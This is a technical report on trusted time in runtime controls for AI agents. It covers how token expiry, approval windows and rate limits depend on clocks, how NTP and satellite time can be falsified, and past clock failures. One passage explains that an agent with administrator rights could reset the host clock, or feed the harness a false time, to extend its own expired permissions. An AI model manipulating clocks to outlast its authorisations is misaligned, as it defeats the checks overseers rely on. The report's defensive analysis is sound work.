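# Trusted Time in Runtime Controls for Autonomous Agents

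## How runtime controls use clocks

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or changing a database record, and software called the harness carries them out as tool calls and applies limits to them. Runtime controls are the checks that the harness and the services it calls make while the agent is working, to decide whether each action may go ahead. Many of these checks compare a date or duration with a clock reading, so a wrong reading can lead to a wrong decision. Trusted time is a time reading that neither the party being controlled nor an attacker can set.

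A hypothetical agent handles refunds for an online shop. It holds an access token, which is a signed statement of what it may do and expires five minutes after issue. Large refunds need a manager's approval that is no more than ten minutes old. The harness also limits the agent to thirty tool calls a minute. When the agent asks to pay a large refund, the payment service checks the token's expiry time against its clock. The harness reads a clock once to work out the approval's age and again to decide which minute the call counts towards. A large refund therefore requires three clock readings on at least two machines.

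Published designs for agents include expiring permissions, repeated approval checks and rate limits. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), every capability an agent holds has a time-to-live, after which the system removes it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) likewise favours short-lived, narrow authority on top of a stable identity record. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a controller that rechecks an earlier approval at dispatch, because circumstances may have changed since it was granted. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) treats rate limits as a "safety valve" against a stolen key or an agent stuck in a loop.

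The payment service could avoid using its clock by asking the issuer on every call whether the token is still valid. Liskov (1991) explained that designers prefer the clock because it replaces a message to another machine with a local calculation. Synchronization sometimes fails, so Liskov thought it best for a system to rely on synchronized clocks only for speed, whereas an expiry check also relies on them for correctness.

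### How a computer keeps time

A computer keeps time with an oscillator, usually a quartz crystal, which produces a signal at a nearly constant rate. A counter adds up the cycles of that signal from the moment the machine powers on. Because the length of a cycle differs between machines, the operating system uses the oscillator's frequency to convert the count into seconds. The count does not include the date or time of day, so the operating system gets these from an outside reference. The reference is often a server that the machine reaches through the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which computers use to set their clocks over the internet, but it can also be a satellite receiver.

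A clock still needs its reference after it is first set because its crystal drifts, mainly with temperature. A crystal that runs 50 parts per million slow loses about 4.3 seconds a day. This is harmless to a five-minute token for a long while, but an uncorrected clock would be ten minutes behind after about four and a half months.

Operating systems offer programs more than one clock. The wall clock gives the date and time of day. A monotonic clock counts elapsed time, never goes backwards and carries no date. According to the Linux manual's *clock_getres(2)* page, a program with the right privileges can set the wall clock, and the wall clock can jump when an administrator changes it. No program can set the monotonic clock, and jumps in the wall clock don't affect it.

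A control that measures a duration on one machine, such as the cap of thirty calls a minute, can use the monotonic clock, so jumps in the wall clock do not affect it. A verifier, the system that checks a token, cannot use a monotonic clock to check an expiry time that another machine wrote into the token. The issuer's monotonic clock counts from the issuer's last start, so its reading is meaningless on the verifier. The two machines need a common calendar, so the verifier has to use its wall clock, which someone can set.

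The monotonic clock also has weaknesses. NTP software corrects drift partly by speeding up or slowing down the system's timekeeping, and according to the Linux manual, these rate adjustments also affect the monotonic clock. A false time reference can therefore make it run at the wrong speed, though it cannot make it jump. The ordinary monotonic clock on Linux also stops while the machine is suspended. In the manual's sample readings, it shows 14 hours and 33 minutes since start, while a second counter that includes suspended time shows 20 hours and 11 minutes. A five-minute permission that started just before a suspension and was timed on the monotonic clock would still have most of its five minutes left when the machine woke. Linux offers the second counter for this reason, and it also offers a raw version of the monotonic clock that ignores rate adjustments.

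Some designs check the two kinds of clock against each other. *Time-Based State-Management of Hash-Based Signature CAs for VPN-Authentication* (2025) describes a system in which a relative timer triggers each scheduled certificate. The system then compares the date with a stored timestamp. If the date has moved by a day while the timer has counted only an hour, something has changed the date.

### What a sound clock does, and how it goes wrong

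*SoK* (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025), a survey of attacks on digital clocks, describes an ideal clock as one that always moves forward, runs at a constant rate, matches the rate of a reference clock, and counts from the same starting point as the reference. On most computers, that starting point is January 1, 1970. An attack breaks one or more of these four properties, and the survey groups attacks by the result.

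A jump, which Nasrullah and Anwar call time travel, instantly moves the clock backwards or forwards. They list it as a breach of both the forward-motion property and the common starting point, although strictly a forward jump breaches only the common starting point. A jump changes the clock offset, which is how far the clock is ahead of true time (positive) or behind it (negative). The offset may then stay constant.

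A wrong rate, or time warping, makes the clock run fast or slow, so its offset grows. A clock that runs one percent slow is 14.4 minutes behind after a day. Because the offset grows gradually, software that looks only for sudden steps will miss it.

Added uncertainty leaves the clock right on average but makes single readings unreliable. A clock that should be accurate to a millisecond may become accurate only to a second. That hardly affects a token valid for five minutes, but a database that orders writes by timestamp may put them in the wrong order, and an investigator may be unable to tell which of two events came first.

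### When a credential stops working

*JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015), the internet standard for a common token format, defines three optional time fields: expiry, not-before and issued-at. A verifier must not accept a token before its not-before time, or at or after its expiry time. It can use the issued-at time to work out the token's age. Because clocks disagree, the standard lets verifiers tolerate a small difference, called leeway, when checking the expiry and not-before times, "usually no more than a few minutes". Docker's registry software, in source code hosted by openSUSE, sets the leeway at 60 seconds.

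Certificates, which tie a name to a cryptographic key so that a computer can confirm whom it is talking to, work similarly. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper et al., 2008) defines a certificate's validity period as running from its "notBefore" date through its "notAfter" date, inclusive. For a device whose certificate has no sensible end date, the standard prescribes the last second of the year 9999. That date is so distant that no plausible clock error affects when the certificate expires, but expiry also doesn't limit its use.

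The effect of a wrong clock on these checks is simple to calculate. Let *e* be the verifier's clock offset. At true time *t* the verifier's clock reads *t* + *e*, and the verifier accepts the token as long as that reading is earlier than the expiry time plus the leeway. It therefore accepts the token until true time reaches

expiry + leeway − *e*.

Suppose the issuer creates the refund agent's token at 12:00 with a five-minute lifetime, so it expires at 12:05. The payment service allows one minute of leeway, so with a correct clock it accepts the token until 12:06. If its clock is ten minutes slow, *e* is −10 minutes, and the service accepts the token until 12:16, sixteen minutes after the issuer created it. The same calculation applies to the manager's approval, with the approval time plus ten minutes in place of the expiry time. If the harness's clock is ten minutes slow and there is no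 leeway, the ten-minute approval lasts twenty minutes.

If the token carries a not-before time of 12:00, the slow service refuses it at first because its clock reads 11:50. It starts accepting the token when its clock reads 11:59, which is 12:09 in true time.

| Verifier's clock | Accepted from, without a not-before time | Accepted from, with a not-before time of 12:00 | Accepted until |
|---|---|---|---|
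| 10 minutes slow | 12:00 | 12:09 | 12:16 |
| 2 minutes slow | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:08 |
| Correct | 12:00 | 12:00 | 12:06 |
| 3 minutes fast | 12:00 | 12:00 | 12:03 |
| 6 minutes fast or more | never | never | never |

With both fields, a clock that is slow by a constant amount mostly shifts the acceptance period instead of lengthening it. The agent's first calls also fail, which may lead someone to investigate. Having both fields helps much less against someone who has copied the token and waits, and not at all if the clock goes back after the token has started to work.

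The issuer's clock matters too, because the issuer writes the expiry time. An issuer whose clock is ten minutes fast stamps the token 12:15 instead of 12:05, which has the same effect as a verifier whose clock is ten minutes slow. Only the difference between the two clocks matters, so if both are wrong by the same amount, the token expires on schedule. Liskov observed that none of the methods in that paper needs clocks close to real time, only clocks that agree and run at about the real rate. The rate matters because if both clocks ran at half speed, they would agree perfectly but a five-minute token would last ten minutes.

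Liskov's example was Kerberos, a login system in which a central service issues tickets that other servers check against their own clocks. The paper treated slow clocks as a minor worry there. Tickets typically lasted much longer than the usual disagreement between clocks, so only a very slow server clock mattered, and a ticket stolen from an unattended workstation was a bigger danger. That reasoning is weaker for the agent's five-minute token. A ten-minute error would barely change a credential that lasts a working day, but it is twice the token's lifetime. Liskov also saw that a security system built on synchronized clocks needs synchronization that can withstand the same attackers, since anyone who could make a server's clock very slow could use tickets long after they expired.

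*Attacking the Network Time Protocol* (Malhotra, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) lists how far an attacker would have to move a clock to affect various systems. Kerberos and services that authenticate each request by its timestamp required a shift of minutes. Amazon's S3 storage service, for instance, accepted requests within a 15-minute window. Attacks on the signatures that protect internet domain names required a shift of months. Attacks on web certificates required years, because the attacker had to set the victim's clock back to a date when an old, compromised certificate was still valid. These figures reflect the lifetimes of 2015, but a shorter lifetime still limits the harm from a stolen credential while reducing the clock error needed to defeat the expiry check. For agent tokens that last minutes, as for Kerberos and S3, an error of minutes is enough.

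### Failures that people notice and failures that they do not

A slow clock is harder to notice than a fast one. If the payment service's clock is ten minutes fast, the service treats every new five-minute token as expired. Refunds stop, customers complain, and someone investigates. Malhotra and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a name server whose clock jumps forward rejects the signatures on internet domain names as expired, and its users can't reach those domains. If the payment service's clock is slow, refunds go through as usual, but the service also accepts expired tokens, which gives customers no reason to complain.

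A fast clock loosens any control that makes an agent wait, such as a not-before time or a delay before a large transfer. It also gives the agent its next allowance of tool calls too soon. Staff may misdiagnose even visible failures. In *Time as an Attack Surface*, an undated white paper from the security consultancy NCC Group, Davis points out that login failures caused by an attack on a clock look like routine drift and can push staff towards insecure workarounds.

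A control fails open if it allows an action when an error occurs, and fails closed if it refuses. According to Malhotra and colleagues, several major web browsers failed open in 2015, accepting a certificate when they could not reach the online service they used to check whether it had been revoked. Security guidance tends to favour failing closed. myctrl.tools' *SC-7(18) Fail Secure*, a copy of a control from the catalogue of the US standards agency NIST, requires that the failure of a device guarding a network boundary not leave the system in an unsecure state. Agent software is moving the same way. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) cites a design decision in Microsoft's agent governance toolkit, accepted on September 13, 2026, to use an "action-bound, fail-closed approval protocol".

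The terms "fail open" and "fail closed" both assume that the control can detect an error. A verifier with a slow clock detects no error when it checks a token that has just expired. It compares its clock with the expiry time, finds the token valid and records a normal success, so a rule to refuse on error is never triggered. This is a silent failure, in which a control stops doing its job without reporting anything unusual. Davis makes the same point about cryptography in general, where signatures verify and connections open as expected even though the underlying clock is wrong. Failing closed, the usual remedy, works only if something else, such as a second clock, first turns the wrong time into a detectable error.

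Sharma, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems*, tested how clock errors affect the records of a language model pipeline spread over several servers in one rack. They synchronized the clocks, then shifted the timestamps of the stage that ran the model by 0 to 50 milliseconds. The records stayed consistent up to 3 milliseconds, but at 5 milliseconds they became contradictory, showing messages arriving before they were sent. The model's outputs remained correct and throughput hardly changed, so conventional monitoring would not have detected the failure.

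The 5-millisecond threshold is specific to that rack, since it depends mainly on how long messages take to travel between servers. The experiment tested logs rather than permissions and involved no attacker, so it doesn't directly show whether an agent could exceed its authority, but it is relevant to whether anyone could later reconstruct what an agent did. During early runs, Sharma and colleagues found that automatic time synchronization had in some cases left their servers more than 600 milliseconds off the reference, over a hundred times the error that spoiled the records. To detect such problems, they built a signal that changes from 1 to 0 whenever the last 30 seconds of records contain an impossible order of events. In longer runs the signal sometimes returned to 1 without any repair, apparently because the clocks had drifted back towards agreement, so an operator who checked only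 its current value could miss the problem.

### Who can set the clock

Whether a clock provides trusted time depends on whom the control is meant to restrain. An attacker on the network between a machine and its time reference may be able to forge, replay or delay the messages that carry the time, without an account on the machine. Delay alone can be enough to mislead the clock, because NTP estimates how long a reply took to arrive by assuming that messages take equally long in both directions. An attacker who slows one direction makes that estimate wrong. Comparing several references is a partial defence. The certificate system in *Time-Based State-Management of Hash-Based Signature CAs for VPN-Authentication* queries three time servers and changes its clock only if most of them agree. This protects it from one bad server, but not from an attacker who controls the path to all three.

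The operator of the host needs no such attack, because an administrator can set the wall clock directly. An intruder who gains administrator rights has the same power. On a rented virtual machine, the counters and timers are supplied by the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer among several virtual ones. Nasrullah and Anwar explain that a malicious hypervisor can shift them or change their speed without notifying the system inside. The monotonic clock is then no safer than the wall clock. The operator's power over the clocks may be acceptable for the refund agent, since the shop runs the host and wants the controls to work. It is not acceptable where the control is meant to restrain the operator, for example a customer who runs licensed software with an end date.

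The agent is the least studied of these parties. An ordinary Linux process cannot set the wall clock, but people sometimes give agents administrator rights to install software or repair a machine. If the harness reads that machine's clock, the agent can change the outcome of its own expiry checks. It could do this without trying to escape control, for instance by correcting a date it thinks is wrong. A harness that accepts a time supplied by the agent has the same weakness, and the agent needs no special privileges to exploit it. Davis warns of this for any policy engine that relies on the client's clock.

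The obvious remedy is to make the checks on other machines. *aiAuthZ* (2026) puts the gateway that authorizes an agent's calls, along with its policy database and rate-limit records, on machines for which the agent has no credentials. Such a gateway can read its own clock, which the agent cannot set, although a network attacker or the gateway's operator still might. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agent systems with operating systems, found no trusted time source that the agent's workload could not set, so this separation does not seem to be standard practice yet.

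## Wrong time over the network: the Naval Observatory error and attacks on NTP

Most computers set their wall clocks with NTP, so a faulty time server, or an attacker who can forge its replies, can change the outcome of expiry checks on many machines at once. NTP servers form a hierarchy, and errors can spread down it. Stratum 1 servers get their time directly from a reference such as an atomic clock or a satellite receiver, stratum 2 servers get theirs from stratum 1, and so on down to stratum 15.

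### How NTP measures a clock's error

*Network Time Protocol Version 4* (Mills, 2010) defines four timestamps for an NTP exchange, which consists of one request and one reply. The client records T1 on its own clock when it sends the request. The server records T2 on its clock when the request arrives and T3 when it sends the reply. The client records T4 when the reply arrives.

Let θ be how far the server's clock is ahead of the client's. Let *a* be the travel time of the request and *b* the travel time of the reply. Then

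T2 − T1 = θ + *a*

T3 − T4 = θ − *b*

Neither line gives θ by itself, because the client doesn't know *a* or *b*. NTP takes the average of the two:

½[(T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)] = θ + (*a* − *b*)/2

The client uses this average as its estimate of θ. The estimate is exact if the two journeys take equally long, and otherwise it is wrong by half the difference between them. The client can also calculate the round-trip delay, δ, by subtracting the time the server spent preparing its reply:

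δ = (T4 − T1) − (T3 − T2) = *a* + *b*

The client can therefore measure how long the two journeys took together but not how the time divides between them. Neither journey can take less than zero time, so the estimate can be off by at most δ/2 in either direction.

Suppose the payment service's clock is 2 seconds slow, each message takes 30 milliseconds to arrive and the server needs 10 milliseconds to reply. Measured in seconds from the moment the service sends its request, T1 is 0, T2 is 2.030, T3 is 2.040 and T4 is 0.070. The estimate is ½(2.030 + 1.970), or 2 seconds, and the round trip is 60 milliseconds. If someone holds the reply back for 400 milliseconds, T4 becomes 0.470 and the estimate falls to 1.8 seconds. The service corrects its clock by too little and stays 0.2 seconds slow. The round trip is now 460 milliseconds, so the largest possible error is half of that, 0.23 seconds.

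An attacker who only delays messages can mislead a client that follows the NTP standard by about a second at most. This is because, according to Mills, the client adds half the round-trip time to an allowance for drift since the last measurement, and stops using a server when the total exceeds about one second. An error of that size hardly matters for a five-minute token, but it is about two hundred times the error that made the records contradictory in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues.

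An attacker has to supply false timestamps to move a clock by minutes or years. The client discards any reply that doesn't contain a matching copy of T1, so T1 acts as a nonce, a value used once to tie a reply to its request. An attacker who cannot see the request has to guess T1, but one on the path between client and server can copy it. *Security flaws in Network Time Protocol make other (security) protocols vulnerable*, an article from SIDN, the organization that runs the Dutch .nl domain, puts the difficulty of guessing at roughly 32 bits of randomness.

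NTP has long offered cryptographic authentication, but Malhotra and colleagues found that hardly anyone used it in 2015. NIST, the US standards agency, for example, gave secret keys only to users who registered by post or fax. Network Time Security (NTS), a later extension, makes authentication practical for public servers.

### How a client filters out wrong servers

A full NTP client queries several servers and compares their answers. For each server, it calculates a range of plausible clock offsets, which is the estimated offset plus or minus the possible error. It then looks for a range on which more than half of the servers agree. If three servers put the client's clock within a few milliseconds of correct and a fourth puts it 12 years fast, the client rejects the fourth. If it finds no majority, it does not adjust the clock. Otherwise, it removes outliers and averages the remaining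 estimates, giving more weight to those with smaller possible errors.

A client needs enough servers to detect a wrong one by comparison. Reilly, Stenn and Sibold (2019), in *Network Time Protocol Best Current Practices*, recommend at least four independent servers of different kinds. A client with one server passes on any error that server has, and a client with two conflicting servers cannot tell which is right. Three servers allow for one failure, but if one becomes unreachable the client is back to two. Four servers can still split evenly, as happened around the leap second of June 2015, an extra second added to keep civil time in step with the Earth's rotation. Some operators spread the second over several hours and others didn't, so many machines that had two servers of each sort could not determine the time.

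The Khronos design draws on many more servers, sampling from a pool of hundreds, according to the IETF, the internet standards body. It resists an attacker who controls less than two thirds of the samples.

The other main safeguard is the panic threshold. If the combined estimate calls for a correction of more than 1,000 seconds (16 minutes and 40 seconds), the program should exit and write a message to the system log under the standard. The University of Delaware's *Clock State Machine* (2011), documentation for the reference NTP program, ntpd, explains that an error that large means something is badly wrong and a person should set the clock. An optional setting exempts the first update after the program starts. A machine may need this exemption if it has been off for a long time or has no battery-powered clock, but it also lets a client accept any date at start-up.

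For smaller errors, ntpd usually speeds up or slows down the clock. On Unix systems it can change the clock's speed by at most 500 parts per million, so removing a one-second error takes about 33 minutes. If the error stays above 128 milliseconds for more than five minutes, it sets the clock directly.

The panic threshold is too wide to protect short-lived credentials. It allows a correction of 15 minutes, which is three times the lifetime of the refund agent's token. If false time made the payment service's clock 15 minutes slow, the service would keep accepting the token that expires at 12:05 until 12:21, including the minute of leeway. SIDN also points out that the threshold doesn't stop an attacker who moves the clock in a series of smaller steps.

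When the program does exit, the time update has failed closed, but the machine keeps running on an uncorrected clock and expiry checks continue as before. With the slow crystal described earlier, the clock would lose about 4.3 seconds a day until someone read the log and restarted the program.

### The Naval Observatory error

On November 19, 2012, two public time servers at the US Naval Observatory, which helps keep official US time, gave the year as 2000. The Observatory's timekeepers apologized and said the error occurred between 21:07 and 21:59 UTC, in a reply that Guldenschuh (2012) forwarded in *NTP issues from 11/19/2012*.

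Bicknell (2012), in the network operators' thread *NTP Issues Today*, logged both servers as 378,691,200 seconds behind. Danielson (2012), in *Year 2000?*, calculated that this is 4,383 days, or exactly 12 years, and suspected a fault common to both servers. Danielson suggested that they might have received a two-digit year as 00 instead of 12. Bambenek (2012), in *Behind the Random NTP Bizarreness of Incorrect Year Being Set*, instead reported that one server had restarted and somehow reverted to 2000. A restart of one server does not by itself explain why both were wrong, and neither account is an official finding.

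Records made at the time show that the accident happened in November 2012, although *Are NTP clients always right?* (Konjerla, Moura and colleagues, 2025) places it in November 2011. Microsoft published Morowczynski's *Did Your Active Directory Domain Time Just Jump To The Year 2000?* (2012) on the day of the accident. The day appears as 56250 in both Bicknell's log and the Observatory's reply. In the running count of days that astronomers use, that number corresponds to November 19, 2012.

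The best-documented damage was to Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organization's users and computers. Its central servers, called domain controllers, handle logins with Kerberos. The top controller takes the time from an outside source, and the other machines take it from the controllers above them, so a wrong date at the top can spread through the whole organization. Morowczynski's *Fixing When Your Domain Traveled Back In Time* (2012), which Microsoft published four days after the error, reports that the worst-affected organizations had no limit on the size of a time correction at their top controller and still had controllers running Windows Server 2003.

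That version set no limit by default, a setting Microsoft later described as "take literally anything". Controllers running Windows Server 2008 or later ignored any time more than 48 hours from their own. Microsoft deliberately set no limit on ordinary member machines, because a limit also stops a machine with a wrong clock from correcting itself. With a limit of one hour, a computer set to 3 a.m. instead of 3 p.m. would stay 12 hours wrong. The limit also gave no protection if a machine adopted the wrong time during a restart.

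Domain controllers copy changes to one another, but some stopped doing so after their clocks were corrected. A controller refuses changes from a partner it has not copied from for a long time, by default 60 or 180 days, because the partner might bring back accounts that administrators have deleted. Controllers that exchanged changes during the error dated their last successful copy to 2000, so the gap appeared to be 12 years once their clocks returned to 2012. A sample log entry from November 21, 2012, in Morowczynski's guide gives the last success as November 19, 2000. Administrators had to check for leftover deleted objects and then temporarily override the safeguard.

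A harness could have a similar problem with the manager's approval. If its clock were a day fast when it recorded the approval, and someone then corrected the clock, the approval would carry tomorrow's date. A simple check that the approval is no more than ten minutes old would keep accepting it for about a day.

The symptoms that Morowczynski describes are mostly refusals and errors: failed logins, denied access to file servers and copying that stopped. A machine that accepted an expired certificate during those 52 minutes would have produced no error. The accident is therefore good evidence that a 12-year jump causes visible failures, but little can be learned from it about how many controls failed silently.

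Malhotra and colleagues add that routers and office telephone exchanges also failed. At least one exchange fault reported at the time seems to have had another cause. A message in the thread *NTP Issues Today* (2012) described an exchange whose alarm showed the year 1970, but that exchange took its time from GPS.

Clients with enough other sources were unaffected. Bicknell's server compared the Observatory's answers with those from its other sources and ignored the Observatory's. A client with three sources, two of them at the Observatory, would have found a majority for the wrong year, because two servers run by one operator count as two votes even though a single fault can affect both. The panic threshold would have stopped such a client from changing its clock if it was already running, but not if it had just started with the exception for first updates.

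### Smaller errors at NIST

NIST had two time failures in December 2025, both far smaller than the Naval Observatory error. Sherman (2025), in *Atomic time source failure at NIST Gaithersburg campus*, told users that the one atomic clock supplying all the internet time servers at the Maryland campus had failed on December 6, jumping by about −10 milliseconds. One server detected the jump and stopped giving out time, and another had shut down for reasons staff could not explain. The rest were still serving time two days later because the error was too small to trigger their automatic response. Some monitoring equipment had failed at the same moment. Sherman planned to switch the servers off if the error grew much larger.

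A second failure affected the campus in Boulder, Colorado. Mains power went off on December 17, at about 22:23 UTC according to Tom's Hardware's *NIST warns several of its Internet Time Service servers may be inaccurate* (2025). *NIST station missing data* (Patla, 2025) describes a planned power cut ahead of severe weather. NIST's *Update on Boulder Internet Time Services and atomic time scale* (2025) reports that a backup generator then failed after running continuously for two days. The laboratory had only battery power for about two hours, until staff started a reserve generator.

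The batteries kept all the atomic clocks running, but public radio station WYSU (2025) reported that some had lost their connection to NIST's measurement and distribution systems. NIST calculates official time as a weighted average of 16 clocks, and that average drifted by 4.8 microseconds, according to Maine Public's *How a power outage in Colorado caused U.S. official time be 4.8 microseconds off* (2025).

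NIST at first warned that the Boulder servers no longer had an accurate reference. It kept the servers on after staff regained some monitoring and saw that the error was probably no more than five microseconds. NIST's *Final update on Dec. 19 incident at Boulder site* (2025) confirmed that limit and concluded that users of the internet service had not been affected. Uneven delays already make time received over the public internet uncertain by about a millisecond, 200 times the five-microsecond limit. Patla separately warned scientific users that the station's data for December 20 and 21 did not represent official time.

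The Boulder error was negligible for an expiry check. It could have changed the lifetime of a five-minute token by five millionths of a second. The Naval Observatory error was about 76 trillion times larger. The 10-millisecond jump in Maryland would not matter to a token either, but it was twice the error that spoiled the records of Sharma and colleagues. It could have had a similar effect on an investigation if some machines had followed the faulty clock and others had not.

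All these failures were accidents. In October 2025 China accused the United States of intruding into its national time centre.

### Attacks on NTP and the protections they defeat

Malhotra and colleagues studied how an attacker could cause errors like the Naval Observatory's. Their results apply to the software of 2015, and developers have since fixed several of the flaws they found.

An attacker who was on the path between a client and its server, or who could divert the client's traffic, could move the client's clock by hours or even years. These attacks mainly exploited the start-up exception to the panic threshold. A variant moved the clock in small steps at moments when the client was unlikely to detect the change.

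Attackers who could not see the traffic had fewer options. They could stop a client from updating its clock, and so let it drift, by misusing the message an overloaded server sends to reduce requests from clients. Developers quickly patched the easiest version of this attack, but a more laborious version remained possible. These attackers could also change the time on some clients by interfering with the way networks split large messages into fragments, but this worked only with certain combinations of client and server systems, so it threatened relatively few machines.

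A scan in April 2015 found about 10 million NTP servers. About 1.7 million were off by at least 10 seconds, and in all 3.7 million were unfit to provide time, for that reason or another. Clients normally reject bad servers, so Malhotra and colleagues thought most of these machines were probably harming only themselves.

The table lists all the clock shifts that Malhotra and colleagues estimated an attacker would need. The effects come from their paper and SIDN's article.

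| Protection or system | Shift needed in 2015 | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kerberos logins | minutes | a server accepts an old login message again |
| Requests authenticated by timestamp | minutes | a service accepts an old request again |
| Bitcoin | hours | a node rejects valid blocks or works on invalid ones |
| Cached domain name records | days | the cache empties early |
| Routing security (RPKI) | days | a network uses an outdated list of authorizations |
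| Signed domain names (DNSSEC) | months | domains become unreachable, or old records pass as current |
| Browser rule requiring encryption (HSTS) | a year | the browser forgets the rule |
| Web certificates (TLS) | years | a browser accepts an old, compromised certificate |

DNSSEC adds signatures to the records that translate internet names into addresses. If a name server's clock jumps forward, signed domains become unreachable, as described earlier. If the clock jumps back, the server may accept a genuine but outdated record, such as one from before a domain name existed. Signatures were recommended to last at most 30 days, so setting the clock back a month could be enough. Users would quickly notice a forward jump, but a backward one might affect only the names an attacker had chosen.

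HSTS lets a website tell a browser to connect to it only over encrypted connections for a set period. If the browser's clock jumps past the end of that period, the rule lapses and the browser may again accept an unencrypted connection. This attack requires moving the clock forward, whereas getting a browser to accept an expired web certificate requires moving it back.

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) secures internet routing with signed statements that record which network may announce which addresses. A signed list, called a manifest, names all the current statements. Manifests typically expire within a day, and they carry rising numbers so that a network can recognize an old one. The number check should work without a clock, but the network's record of the latest number also expires. A clock that jumps forward can cause the network to discard that record, and if the clock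 then goes back, the network may accept an old manifest. The network can then lose its connection to addresses whose authorization is missing from the old list. A service that keeps revocation lists for agent credentials could have the same weakness if its record of the newest list expires.

Some of these effects are avoidable. A domain name record arrives with a remaining lifetime in seconds, but software that caches it often converts that lifetime into an expiry date on the wall clock. SIDN reports that researchers advised developers to keep the lifetime as a duration instead, and that Unbound, a widely used name server program, now does so. This doesn't work for DNSSEC signatures because they carry calendar dates.

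Limiting how far time software can correct a clock helps long-lived protections most. A 1,000-second limit stops a single jump large enough to defeat most entries in the table, but it allows a jump of several minutes, which can defeat Kerberos or timestamped requests. Newer Windows controllers allow corrections of up to 48 hours.

### Tests of time software in 2025

Konjerla and colleagues at SIDN Labs, Delft University of Technology and the software company Tweede Golf tested whether eight current clients would accept false time. Five were full NTP clients. The other three, the defaults on macOS, Windows and Ubuntu Linux, use the Simple Network Time Protocol (SNTP), a reduced form of NTP that doesn't require a client to compare servers or apply a panic threshold.

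The tests assumed that the attacker had already directed the client to servers the attacker controlled. Each client first received the correct time, and then all three of its servers began to give the same wrong time. Konjerla and colleagues tried six offsets, from 900 seconds to two years, and ran each test for at least eight hours.

| Client | 900 seconds | 1, 2 and 3 months | 1 and 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
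| macOS default | moved | moved | moved |
| timesyncd (Ubuntu default at the time) | moved | moved | moved |
| W32Time (Windows default) | moved | not moved | not moved |
| Chrony, ntpd, NTPsec, NTPD-RS and OpenNTPD | not moved | not moved | not moved |

The two-year change took 13 minutes and eight queries on timesyncd, and two hours and 13 queries on macOS. According to its documentation, Windows limits a single correction to two weeks, so Konjerla and colleagues also tried a one-week offset, which Windows accepted after 36 hours and 136 queries. They warn that several changes within the limit might add up to a larger one, but they did not test this.

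None of these tests involved an AI agent, but a harness on an affected machine would read the same wall clock as every other program there. On Ubuntu with timesyncd, the attack moved that clock by two years in 13 minutes, so it could succeed within a single working session. All three default clients accepted a change of 900 seconds, which would defeat a five-minute expiry.

The default clients rely on few servers, which partly explains the results. In normal operation, timesyncd queried only one of its three available servers. Windows used one at a time, and macOS used two. But more servers would not have helped in this experiment, because all of them returned the same false time.

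A panic threshold explains why the full clients refused to move by months or years, but 900 seconds is below the standard threshold and the servers all agreed. Konjerla and colleagues don't explain why the clients refused that offset too. They also cite experiments published by Ahmed Mahlous in 2024, which tested four of the same clients and in which an attacker on the network path shifted clocks by multiples of 1,000 seconds. The 2025 results therefore show that full clients are safer under the conditions tested, but an attacker may still be able to move their clocks under other conditions.

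One full client, NTPD-RS, crashed about 30 minutes into the test, when the offset it calculated exceeded its panic threshold. Konjerla and colleagues reported the crash to the developers as a fault, although the NTP standard specifies that a client should exit in that situation. Whether the client crashes or exits deliberately, the clock keeps its old time but receives no more corrections.

Apple received the findings in March 2025 and did not regard the problem as a vulnerability. It replied that users may choose their own time server and should take care when changing the default. Konjerla and colleagues then tried to attack a Mac that still used Apple's own server. Interfering with name lookups failed because Apple has additional protections for them, but sending false replies through a router they controlled moved the clock by up to 30 years. Apple judged this to be outside the scope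 of macOS security because the attacker controlled the router. Meeting that condition is difficult in a data centre, but less so when the target is a laptop on a stranger's wireless network.

The developers of timesyncd replied that they were working on support for NTS. NTS would let the client confirm which server had answered, but it would not protect a client configured to use a dishonest server. Konjerla and colleagues record no reply from Microsoft. As of October 2025, they considered the macOS and Windows clients still in need of a fix. Ubuntu planned to replace timesyncd with Chrony that month.

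They also checked whether an attacker could still use the messages that Malhotra and colleagues had studied to stop clients from updating their clocks. This test covered only the five full clients. Chrony, NTPsec and OpenNTPD ignored the messages. NTPD-RS responded to one type by sending about 1,800 queries a second, a bug that its developers fixed. The results for ntpd are less clear because the text says it continued to query its servers, but a summary table lists it as having stopped after one type of message.

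Clocks can also go wrong on these systems without an attack. Windows Home requests the time only about every nine hours. If the computer is asleep or off then, it skips the update and waits another nine hours. The clock on a laptop used for short periods could go uncorrected for days or weeks.

A larger error could occur on February 7, 2036, when the 32-bit field that NTP uses to count seconds from the start of 1900 runs out and returns to zero. A client that doesn't allow for this will read the new time as 1900. Konjerla and colleagues simulated the change and found that OpenNTPD calculated an error of 136 years and did not update its clock, probably because it treated the correct time as an attack.

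## Wrong time from satellites: aircraft clocks and mobile base stations

Many stratum 1 servers, at the top of the NTP hierarchy, take their time from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) such as GPS and Galileo, so a false satellite signal can affect computers that have no satellite receiver. Aircraft and mobile phone networks also set their clocks by GNSS. The evidence on what happens when satellite time is wrong comes mainly from those two industries and does not involve AI agents.

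### Why a receiver has to calculate the time

Each satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts the time and its orbital data. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. This measurement depends on the receiver's clock, which is usually cheap and has a large error. *Protecting GNSS Against Intentional Interference* (2022) explains that the receiver therefore has to estimate its clock error along with its position. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a receiver whose clock is one microsecond fast measures every satellite as about 300 metres too far away.

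Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, give the standard equation for each satellite *j*:

ρⱼ = ‖x − xⱼ‖ + *cb*

Here ρⱼ is the measured distance, x is the receiver's position, xⱼ is the satellite's position, *c* is the speed of light and *b* is the receiver's clock offset. The three coordinates of x and the offset *b* make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. The receiver can separate clock error from position because a clock error adds the same amount to every measured distance, whereas a change of position lengthens some distances and shortens others.

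The receiver therefore calculates position and time together, and false signals can corrupt both. This calculation corrects the clock by small fractions of a second. The date comes from data the satellites broadcast, so a false signal can also carry a wrong date.

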